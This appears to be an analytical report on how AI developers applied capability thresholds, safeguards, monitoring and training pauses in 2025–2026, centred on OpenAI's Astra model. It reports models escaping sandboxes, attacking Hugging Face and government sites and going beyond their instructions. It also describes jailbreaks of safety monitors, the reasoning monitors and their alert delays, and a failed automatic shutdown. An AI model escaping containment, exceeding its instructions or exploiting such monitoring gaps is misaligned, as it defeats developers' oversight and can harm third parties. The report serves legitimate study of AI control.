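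Anthropic had little reason to return to ASL-2. Each new model was more capable than Opus 4, so a finding that Opus 4 was safe under ASL-2 would not have applied to its successors. Anthropic had also already paid to build the classifiers and security controls, so removing them would have saved only the cost of running them.

### OpenAI's two High designations

OpenAI took the same step in biology two months after Anthropic. On 17 July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it did "not have definitive evidence that this model could meaningfully help a novice" cause severe biological harm, which is its threshold for High capability, but it treated the model as High anyway.

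OpenAI reasoned that its previous models were already on the cusp of High, and that a series of improvements could bring a model to High even if each looked minor by itself. ChatGPT agent's test results fit that pattern. It did no better than earlier models on questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, and it remained below the median expert's score of 42 per cent on questions about faulty laboratory protocols. But it correctly answered four of ten very hard questions that depended on searching the scientific literature, whereas OpenAI's earlier o3 model had averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts thought it could significantly help people who already had laboratory experience, though they also found mistakes that could waste months of a semi-experienced user's work.

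Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without such safeguards. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the company for acting without definitive evidence and recommended the approach to other developers. The forum commentary *ChatGPT Agent* criticized OpenAI for not saying whether it claimed to meet its own security standard for High models, and said the standard was too vague for outsiders to check such a claim. Anthropic at least described its security controls in enough detail for outsiders to ask specific questions about them.

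The first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity was GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) again says that the company lacked "definitive evidence" that the model reached High, and explains that it could not rule this out.

OpenAI had studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm and concluded that each required three skills: finding advanced weaknesses, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to attack at scale. It chose a benchmark for each skill and set a "canary" threshold on it. A model could pass all three thresholds without having High capability, since the simulated networks had no active defenders and were tidier than real ones. But for earlier models, OpenAI had treated failure on any one benchmark as enough to rule out High capability.

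GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to pass all three. It completed 12 of 15 attack scenarios on simulated networks, compared with 8 for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. It exploited 90 per cent of the flaws in a set of web applications, up from 87 per cent, and matched its predecessor in hacking contests. However, it completed none of the multi-stage attacks that the security company Irregular tested it on under realistic constraints.

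Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high'" for cybersecurity, as if the company had confirmed that it reached that level. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, thought OpenAI had handled the designation correctly and argued that the distinction between confirming a High capability and being unable to rule it out should not matter: "If you don't know that it isn't High, then it is High."

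OpenAI did not apply that rule consistently within the same launch. It assumed that GPT-5.3-Codex had the hacking ability because it could not rule it out, but it did not assume that the model could work autonomously over long periods, even though it had no robust tests for that. OpenAI had noticed that its framework could be read as requiring safeguards for any internal use of a model that was High in cybersecurity, but said it had meant to require them only if the model also had this autonomy. It relied on substitutes for the missing tests, said it had no evidence that the model was autonomous in this way, and went ahead with monitoring that it acknowledged would not meet the standard. The launch later drew a legal complaint.

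Besides being uncertain about the model, OpenAI did not know how well its safeguards would hold. Hired testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks of the system that monitors conversations, and found six complete ones. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, needed about ten hours to develop one that worked on 78 per cent of a set of prohibited requests, with up to 200 attempts at each. OpenAI judged the remaining risk acceptable, partly because users who got past the monitor could still lose their accounts. The share of the risk that a measure removes (*r* in the expected-cost rule) may be as hard to estimate as the chance that the model is dangerous (*p*).

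### Google's alert for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

On 1 August 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Gemini that explores several lines of reasoning at once. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that the model had reached the alert threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That threshold is below the critical capability level, at which a model substantially increases a poorly resourced attacker's ability to cause mass casualties.

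The evidence came from multiple-choice tests and expert assessments of longer answers. Deep Think scored higher than earlier models on every multiple-choice benchmark that Google reported, and its longer answers were often more detailed and sometimes more accurate. Google regards the knowledge in such questions as necessary but not sufficient for causing severe harm, and said it needed more detailed study to decide whether the model had reached the critical level.

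Without waiting for that study, Google added measures to block dangerous answers, monitored use for serious abuse, prepared to restrict abusive accounts and had testers attack the protections. It then relied on an internal safety case that these measures addressed the risks it had found. Its security already matched what its framework recommends for a model at the critical level, so Google did not need to strengthen it.

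Google's framework asks only for a response plan after an alert, and the company has responded to some alerts less urgently. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an alert threshold in cybersecurity, and Deep Think later did too. Google added safeguards and tested more often, but it said neither model had reached the critical level, since Deep Think completed only 3 of the 13 hardest tasks in one set of hacking tests. Such an alert can last a long time. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* records that a later model had also reached the cybersecurity alert threshold but not the critical level.

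### What users pay

These safeguards also burden people who want nothing dangerous. Anthropic expected its classifiers to affect only a narrow range of requests and to add a "moderate" amount of computation, but its activation report does not include how often they block legitimate requests. Google found that Deep Think was 9.9 per cent worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro at following instructions while remaining safe, and that it sometimes refused harmless requests. Google measured the whole model, so the result does not show how much the weapons safeguards contributed.

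OpenAI published more, including results from testing the monitors on deliberately difficult cases, such as earlier successful jailbreaks and requests close to the line between low and high risk. The table shows how much of the dangerous material each monitor caught and how many of its flags were correct.

| Monitor, tested on hard cases | Share of dangerous material caught | Share of flags that were correct |
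|---|---|---|
| Biology, ChatGPT agent | 83.8% | 64.7% |
| Cybersecurity, users' prompts to GPT-5.3-Codex | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| Cybersecurity, GPT-5.3-Codex's responses | 88.8% | 24.1% |

For each response that the cybersecurity monitor flagged correctly, it flagged about three wrongly. OpenAI accepted this because it preferred to catch more of the dangerous material. The figures do not describe ordinary use, where most requests are easier to classify but dangerous ones are much rarer, which lowers the share of correct flags. For example, a million requests might include 100 dangerous ones. A monitor that caught 80 per cent of those and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 harmless requests would flag 80 dangerous requests and about 1,000 harmless ones.

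When GPT-5.3-Codex's safeguards wrongly flag a request, they usually send it to a weaker model rather than refuse it. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that suspicious requests go to GPT-5.2 and that the company expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, a developer's account (Vaughan, 2026), points to dozens of complaints from people whose legitimate work had triggered the switch. Repeated flags can move all of a user's requests to the weaker model until the user resolves the flags through OpenAI's programme for trusted users or the restriction expires.

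Security professionals bear much of this burden, because testing a system's defences looks a lot like attacking it. OpenAI warned them that they might be affected while it adjusted its classifiers. False alarms also reduce safety directly, since reviewers working through many harmless cases may take longer to find a real attacker. None of the companies has quantified these losses, so outsiders cannot tell whether the safeguards passed a test like the expected-cost rule.

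### How reversible the safeguards are

A company can switch off a classifier, or loosen it gradually by exempting trusted users, so a mistaken precaution is fairly easy to correct. But if the model really is dangerous and someone gets past the safeguards, the company cannot take back the help the model gave them.

Safeguards also take little extra work to extend to another model once a company has built them. OpenAI had worked on biological safeguards for more than a year by the time it released ChatGPT agent. In August 2025, it gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same High designation in biology, with almost the same statement about lacking definitive evidence. In February 2026, it applied the existing biological safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex as well.

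Adding safeguards early also gives a company less reason to find out whether they are necessary. If it intends to keep them in any case, it has little reason to spend months on a laboratory trial. Skipping the trial may be harmless for the model in question, but other people could use the result. A government deciding how urgently to tighten controls on DNA suppliers would want to know whether novices can make a pathogen with a model's help. So would a developer about to publish the weights of a similar model, since users could remove any safeguards from it.

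The company still has to show that the model is below the next threshold. Anthropic could show this for Opus 4 in May 2025 because the model had hardly improved on the skills covered by ASL-4. OpenAI could not show it for Astra in August 2026.

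## Pausing work while tests continue: OpenAI's Astra model

Within a few days, tests of Astra indicated large advances in programming and hacking, experts gave their own assessments, and OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability. It reached that conclusion on the night of 6 August 2026 and published it the next day. OpenAI had not set a release date, so the pressing question was what its own staff could safely do with a model they were still training and testing.

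### From the finding to the release

Earlier that week, at the Black Hat security conference, members of OpenAI's technical staff said the company was already slowing its testing while it upgraded its security, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

On 7 August, OpenAI paused all internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and tests. The monitors read the model's written reasoning and can alert security staff, who review and interrupt risky activity. OpenAI also planned to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test Astra. It planned to recommend security controls to outside testers because hacking tests are no safer when run on their computers.

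OpenAI said it was applying the same principle as in June 2025, when it described how it would strengthen its safeguards as its models approached the High threshold in biology. But it was then preparing for a level its models had not reached, whereas Astra might already have reached Critical and was running on OpenAI's machines.

On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run and many smaller jobs involving Astra were still on hold. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, it announced that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs at that point.

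The company released the model as GPT-6 Astra soon afterwards. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that, by 11 September, OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because Astra was using so much computing power. OpenAI therefore went from being unable to rule out its highest level of danger to selling access to the model in about five weeks at most.

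### Separating the pauses by cause

Astra was only one reason for the slowdown. Another was a July incident that did not involve Astra, described in OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. During internal hacking tests with reduced safeguards, other OpenAI models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

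The table includes a later pause, in September, which had a different cause again.

| When | What OpenAI stopped | Why | What allowed work to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| July, straight after the Hugging Face incident | Running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access | The incident | A safety check of each job |
| Two weeks, apparently over by 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | The incident and, in one of OpenAI's accounts, early evidence about Astra | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring |
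| From 7 August | Astra activities that fell short of the stricter security | Doubt about Astra | Moving each activity to a secure environment |
| Until 28 August | The largest reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra | Both | New safety and security requirements |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluating the most capable models, and running them with tools | A research model's escape from a restricted environment | Repairs and further attempts to break the controls |

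OpenAI has explained the two-week pause in two ways. On 18 August it cited both the Hugging Face incident and the preliminary evidence about Astra. The same day, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quoted the company saying its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the incident had made them more urgent. On 1 September OpenAI said only that the pause followed the incident and gave it time to harden its training infrastructure.

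The dates suggest that the incident came first. OpenAI described the two-week pause in the past tense on 18 August. If the pause was over by then, it must have begun by 4 August, at least two days before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. Early test results may have contributed to the pause, but the conclusion itself came too late to cause it. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates OpenAI's first halt to July, after the company disclosed the attack.

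The two-week pause is poor evidence that OpenAI's capability thresholds work, because the company would probably have paused some training even if it had never tested Astra. The restrictions of 7 August are better evidence, because OpenAI adopted them the day after it found that it could not rule out Critical, and they applied specifically to Astra.

Still, the two causes reinforced each other. In the expected-cost rule, Astra's test results raised *p*, the chance that the model had crossed the threshold. The July incident raised *q*, the chance that an unprotected model past the threshold would cause severe harm, because less capable models had already escaped OpenAI's test environments. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* (2026) counted at least three such escapes in three weeks. The benefit of a pause depends on *p* times *q*, so if each had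 doubled, the benefit would have quadrupled.

### What kept running

If OpenAI had switched Astra off, it would not have found out whether the model was Critical. Elicitation requires running the model with tools, many attempts and few restrictions, and a model that is good at hacking is most dangerous under those conditions. The Hugging Face incident happened during such tests. A developer therefore has to make the tests safe, unless it is willing to shelve the model.

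OpenAI let a job continue if its environment was secure enough. By 18 August, some training and evaluation of Astra met the new requirements. OpenAI was also training on a smaller scale to study how its models behaved and to check its safeguards before starting the largest run. The other jobs had to wait until engineers had moved them to more secure environments, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. (Alignment work aims to make a model behave as its developers intend.)

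Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) accurately reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some releases or pausing some work, "but neither is stopping". OpenAI had to keep testing Astra to find out what it could do, but it was less clear that training to make the model more capable also had to continue, since OpenAI did not need that training to assess the existing model.

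### The conditions for continuing

OpenAI's first new condition was that jobs running model-written or other untrusted code had to use a stronger sandbox, an environment that limits what the code can reach. OpenAI also designed its network controls so that breaking into one job or supporting service would not be enough to reach the internet or another internal network. Work involving Astra had to meet the strictest requirements. OpenAI was also investing in using its own models to continuously attack these barriers and find weaknesses.

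OpenAI had previously focused its monitoring on internal use of its frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It did not monitor some other jobs in which models used tools. The new rules required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. On 7 August, OpenAI extended this requirement to every use of Astra with tools.

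The monitoring has several stages. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token, the unit in which a model produces text. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. The investigators use more computing power, so OpenAI runs them only on what the detectors flag.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects something worrying. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

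This applies the logic of "cannot rule out" to a single alert. If the staff remain unsure, the default is to pause, even without proof that the model did anything wrong. The time limits are fairly loose, though, and an hour could pass between the first sign of trouble and the pause even if everyone meets them.

Monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, though this varies widely between jobs. OpenAI also reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the security work, but gave no figures. The monitoring and the security work both count towards *C*, the cost of the interim measure, and the extra computing for monitoring continues after a pause ends.

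The monitors depend partly on the model's written reasoning, which may have become less informative. In the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni mention that Korbak had worked on finding the cause of a drop in the "monitorability" of Astra-class models' reasoning. All three were safety researchers at OpenAI until it dismissed them in October. If the reasoning reveals less, monitors have to rely more on the model's actions and internal activity, and isolation has to stop more of what they miss.

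### The evidence that Astra was Critical

Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. That result alone was not conclusive, because information about known flaws is often public and OpenAI worried that Astra's training data had included some of it.

OpenAI therefore assembled a newer set of 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. All had become public between June and August 2026, so Astra was less likely to have learned about them in training. Astra gained the ability to run its own code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, while producing far less text.

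Astra also found and exploited two previously unreported flaws, which OpenAI was disclosing to the software's maintainers. This is stronger evidence than the benchmark scores, because it could not have copied the answers from public reports.

Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and built working attacks. It escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer, and in the operating system it went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

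OpenAI could settle the question with so few examples because a few real successes can establish that a capability exists. Ruling one out is harder, since a model may have the capability despite failing hundreds of times. If Astra had narrowly failed these tests, OpenAI might still have been undecided in December.

Even so, the conclusion took some judgement. The first part of OpenAI's definition requires attacks on "many" hardened systems without human intervention, but OpenAI described successes against only a few. Its 1 September summary was also slightly looser than the definition, because it described Astra as able to carry out such attacks "without a person guiding each step", which would allow some human help. OpenAI based its finding on all of its evidence, including unpublished results. If the finding was wrong, the error was towards stricter safeguards.

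On 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, a simulated network it had built and its hardest hacking test so far. The network had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, compromised the network without human help in every completed run, and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute considered the results consistent with OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models.

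Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The formula for a run of failures also applies to a run of successes. If the runs were independent, a model with a success rate below 0.05^(1/12), or about 78 per cent, would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of succeeding every time. Twelve successes therefore show that the model is reliable at this task, although 12 failures would have ruled out only success rates above 22 per cent.

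The institute tested the models without their usual safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than the institute intended. An attack on a real company could therefore be harder. But the result is evidence on whether Astra can carry out a whole attack on a protected network by itself, which OpenAI's published tests covered less well. It also makes it very unlikely that the August finding was a false alarm.

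The model needed five hours for the whole attack. OpenAI's alert rules can allow an hour before a pause, which is a fifth of that time.

### Releasing a model at the highest level

OpenAI could release a Critical model under its framework if the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm, and on 1 September it judged that Astra's safeguards did. It considered the danger that someone might use Astra to attack protected systems and the danger that Astra might take harmful actions nobody had authorised. The second danger also exists during development, so the monitoring had to cover the work of OpenAI's own researchers.

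OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of prohibited hacking requests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, if each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59 per cent chance of getting past the refusals at least once. They would also have to get past separate classifiers, and OpenAI could detect the abuse later and close the account. OpenAI set stricter limits for accounts it considered risky. It initially reserved the most advanced hacking features for a small group of testers and planned to extend them to defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme.

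OpenAI tested whether Astra would take actions outside its instructions. It took the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident and added tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56 per cent of the tests. Astra never tried to, and it still solved some of the tasks legitimately. In another test, an automatic reviewer blocked an action, and Astra never tried to get around the block.

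These are large improvements, but models can often recognise a test and might then behave better than they would in real use. OpenAI also monitored Astra after release with a system that can stop a task automatically, and warned users that this might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to hacking.

Good results for one version may not hold for the next. On 28 September, OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because, in the words of its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, it "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the new version was more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI held the model back because of how it behaved, which no capability threshold covers, and not because of any doubt about its hacking ability.

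### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In August it paused part of its work on Astra and continued the rest. Whether this complied depends on when the rule took effect and what OpenAI had specified by then.

OpenAI had said only that Astra might be Critical, and its framework is less clear about a model in that position than about one determined to be Critical. Some early reports treated the matter as simpler. Fortune wrote on 18 August that OpenAI had determined that Astra was a Critical risk, and that the framework had committed the company to pausing development at that point. The Next Web thought the steps of 7 August followed the framework's rules for such a capable model.

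On the reading more favourable to OpenAI, the duty to halt began only on 1 September, when Astra was found to be Critical. Until then, the framework could have required at most additional safeguards. OpenAI added these and also paused work, which was more than it had to do.

On the stricter reading, those safeguards already had to be good enough for a Critical model. Unless OpenAI had privately decided what safeguards such a model needs, it should have stopped all development of Astra on 7 August, including the training it allowed to continue.

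The favourable reading, that "further development" means making a model more capable, fits the framework's wording better. On that reading, the hold on the largest run was close to a halt in development. If the term covered all training, the clause would also have stopped work that made the model safer, since it is hard to see how OpenAI could have improved Astra's refusals without training it.

From 1 September, the clause clearly applied, so OpenAI's defence has to be that it had already specified what a Critical model needs. There is some evidence for this. OpenAI had announced its rules on isolation and monitoring on 18 August, and it restarted the large run only after putting new requirements in place. When it announced the finding, it also said that safeguards for models at Astra's level must "robustly prevent" attackers from using the model against hardened systems, and must rapidly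 detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself.

However, these descriptions are mostly goals. They give a reviewer no limit on how many attacks a safeguard may miss or how long it may take to contain a harmful action. OpenAI had also not yet published its promised revision of the framework. If "specified" means a written standard that others can check, OpenAI should have halted development, but if an internal standard is enough, it did not have to, provided that one existed.

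The restart on 28 August is the hardest step to defend. The run was for future versions of Astra, so it was further development in the ordinary sense. If OpenAI's reviewers were still undecided that day, the duty to halt probably did not yet apply. If they had already concluded that Astra was Critical, the duty applied, and OpenAI needed a finished standard before it resumed. OpenAI gave the night of its August finding but only the announcement date for the later Critical finding, so these dates do not show whether the reviewers had decided by 28 August.

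OpenAI therefore probably complied with the wording of its framework until late August. After that, whether it complied depends on internal requirements that outsiders have seen only in outline.

### The pause in September

On 20 September, an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and nobody halted the run manually for another two and a half hours.

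Under OpenAI's August rule, staff were supposed to pause an activity if they could not clear a serious alert within 30 minutes. In this case, they took five times as long. The monitoring had worked well, so the failure came after the alert. A developer that relies on monitoring to keep running a possibly dangerous model also has to test whether it can stop the model.

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and running them with tools, until 1 October. It announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites during the summer. According to Condon, the company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again in future.

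The September pause covered evaluations, many of which had to continue in August because OpenAI could only learn what Astra could do by testing it. This time, OpenAI needed to know whether it could contain and stop its models. Engineers could fix the controls while the models were idle and then try to break the repaired controls, so OpenAI could stop more of its work without taking longer to find out.

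It also did not have to decide whether the research model had crossed a threshold. Even a fairly weak model can reveal a hole in its containment, and a stronger one might use the same hole to do more damage. The model had indisputably left its environment, while people can argue about whether a benchmark score amounts to Critical capability. The disadvantage of waiting for an incident is that something has to go wrong first, and capability thresholds are meant to make a company act before that happens.

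OpenAI was stricter with the September model than with Astra. It decided not to resume that model's training and to start a new run with improvements to alignment instead. By November, OpenAI was conducting frontier training without live internet access, and a central system could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This system addresses the failed shutdown but does not shorten the time people take to decide to give the order.

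### Safety cases before training continues

On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI published its early guidelines for safety cases in frontier training. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) treats a safety case as an argument for deploying a system in a particular setting. OpenAI wants to make the argument earlier, while the model is still in training.

Showing that a training run is safe is harder in one respect than showing that a release is safe. Before a release, testers can examine the finished model, but during a training run the model is still changing and might gain a dangerous ability halfway through. The developer therefore has to argue that the run would be safe even if the model turned out to be more capable than expected, not just show that it lacks the ability at the start.

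*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, describes three parts to the argument. First, OpenAI wants developers to check their training data and scoring for flaws that would reward bad behaviour, and to track whether a model recognises tests and adjusts to them. Second, the environments that hold the model need several layers of protection and constant attempts to break them. Third, monitoring has to catch the known kinds of misbehaviour, and the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time.

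That last rule would not have been enough on 20 September, when someone acknowledged the alert after three minutes but the run continued. Another guideline, which fits the incident better, says that if staff discover a problem that could invalidate a safety case, such as a new security flaw, they must immediately begin a prepared plan to pause all affected runs.

Reviewers can approve a run without settling whether the model is Critical if they have good evidence that a sandbox would contain even a Critical model. Otherwise, they must delay the run.

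But the developer then has to show that its containment works, which can be just as uncertain. OpenAI spent about two months strengthening its research environments after the Hugging Face incident, and a model still got out of one in September. A safety case written on 19 September might have looked convincing. OpenAI acknowledges that it will be difficult to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected complications.

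The guidelines include an internal challenge meant to catch such errors. Once a team has written its safety case, a colleague looks for flaws in the argument and independently estimates the risk in a dissenting report, and the team has to respond. Senior leaders, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The leader responsible for the run is accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI considers this in performance reviews. Internal oversight bodies can see the case, and auditors are supposed to get enough access to check its claims.

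This works only if the colleague who writes the dissenting report feels free to criticise a project that senior staff want to continue. Wang, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, had helped lead its safety cases programme. Korbak and colleagues wrote in their letter that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said it had dismissed the three researchers for a "breach of trust" over sensitive information and denied that the firings were about safety concerns.

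## Who decides, and the criticism that thresholds are judgement calls

In every case so far, the company that built the model also judged whether it had crossed a threshold. OpenAI's and Anthropic's written procedures specify who sees the evidence and who approves the outcome, but leave those people a lot of freedom in weighing the evidence. Critics object that a threshold applied this way restrains a company only as much as its leaders want.

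### From test results to a decision

At OpenAI, staff compile the automated test results into a Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to interpret them. The Safety Advisory Group reads the report and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they designate, then decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and reverse it.

OpenAI's leadership appoints the advisory group's members and chair. Leadership can also decide without the group's advice, so the group cannot block a decision by withholding it. The board committee has more power, but OpenAI's framework does not require the committee to approve decisions in advance. If the chief executive had decided that Astra was below Critical, that decision would have stood unless the directors intervened.

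A finding that a model has reached a threshold depends partly on test scores, but it also "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how sound the tests were. Reviewers can therefore discount a high score on a flawed test, or act on an expert's warning even when the scores are not concerning. The advisory group also approves the threat models behind the thresholds, decides whether the framework covers a borderline model, and assesses whether the safeguards are good enough.

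The framework may limit this freedom. It describes a finding of "not crossed" only for models that scored below the indicative thresholds on automated tests. On a strict reading, if a model scores higher, the group must either find that it has crossed the capability threshold or order a deep dive. But OpenAI lists these only as steps the group *can* take, so the group could probably clear such a model without a deep dive.

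OpenAI's written procedure stayed the same while the company was assessing Astra, but different people became responsible for carrying out parts of it. In August 2026 the company dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press reports. Axios reported that month that the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, had recently left.

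Under version 2 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, decided whether a model had reached a threshold. They also propose changes to the policy, according to a company statement in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. The board approves the changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic describes as an independent body meant to keep the company accountable.

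In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. The Trust did not request a review of the August report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the Trust should at least request one next time.

### Words without a measure

Reviewers also need judgement because the thresholds contain words that nobody has quantified. The table lists some from OpenAI's framework.

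| Wording | Threshold | What OpenAI leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Meaningful" assistance to novices | High, biology and chemistry | How much help counts |
| "Reasonably hardened" targets | High, cybersecurity | How strong the defences must be |
| "Many hardened" critical systems | Critical, cybersecurity | How many systems, and how strong their defences must be |
| "Novel strategies" for attacks | Critical, cybersecurity | How far an attack must differ from known ones |
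| A "highly performant mid-career" research assistant | High, AI self-improvement | How good the assistant must be, and at which tasks |
| A generation's progress in a fifth of the time, for "several months" | Critical, AI self-improvement | How many months, and what counts as a generation beyond one example |

OpenAI defines some of the related terms. In biology, a novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and reviewers must compare the model's help with the help available from 2021 tools. But two reviewers could accept both definitions and the same trial results and still disagree about whether a 40 per cent improvement is meaningful.

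In cybersecurity, the two levels differ partly in whether a target is "reasonably hardened" or "hardened". Astra's published successes against one hardened browser and one hardened operating system would count as "many" if that meant two, but not if it meant ten.

The Future of Life Institute compared five companies' 2025 frameworks with the European Union's code of practice, which calls for clear and measurable thresholds. It found no clear mapping between Anthropic's or OpenAI's thresholds and specific tests. Anthropic acknowledged that it was unsure how to set a specific threshold for weapons, and instead kept a list of worrying capabilities that it shared only with selected organisations.

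Numerical thresholds alone would not solve the problem. xAI's framework required its model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on the MASK benchmark. The institute found that neither limit was tied to a particular threat or safeguard. A very dangerous model could also meet the first limit by reliably refusing to answer.

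### Asking staff whether a model could replace them

Anthropic came to rely more on judgement as its tests for automated AI research became too easy. Its AI R&D-4 threshold, in force until February 2026, was the ability to do all of an entry-level researcher's work. By the time it released Claude Opus 4.5, its models scored close to the maximum on every test it used for this threshold, according to a thread that wunan quoted on the forum LessWrong.

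Anthropic also surveyed its staff. Heavy users of Opus 4.5 reported that it made them about twice as productive at the median and more than three times as productive on average. The thread's author suspected that the figures were inflated, but said that, if accurate, they implied faster progress than the most aggressive forecasts predicted. Another commenter dismissed the figures, citing METR research in which people overestimated how much AI helped them.

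Even accurate figures would not have settled the question. A model might double a researcher's output by writing code quickly but still be unable to plan a project or notice a misleading result. Such a model would be very useful but could not replace a junior colleague.

Anthropic called the assessments it used to clear Opus 4.6 "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, in its first risk report under the new version of its policy, it argued that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research.

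METR (2026) reviewed that argument and found the evidence inadequate. It thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and had considered only full automation, although AI could speed up research dangerously before it replaced researchers.

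The missing answer may matter more than it seems, because a capability threshold concerns the most a model can do, and the person who gets the most out of a model may know something their colleagues do not. One well-informed "yes" could therefore outweigh several "no"s. The respondents also worked for the company whose obligations depended partly on their answers, and this could have influenced what they said even if they tried to be honest.

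METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. It agreed because it had other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any important field. METR therefore accepted Anthropic's conclusion but not its reasons for it, which suggests that a correct conclusion is weak evidence that the process behind it was sound.

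### The sabotage risk reports

The sabotage risk reports that Anthropic promised at the launch of Opus 4.5 address whether a model might act on its own, against its developer's intentions, in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Because the developer can use evidence about the model's behaviour and the controls around it, as well as its abilities, the developer does not need to settle whether the model could replace a researcher.

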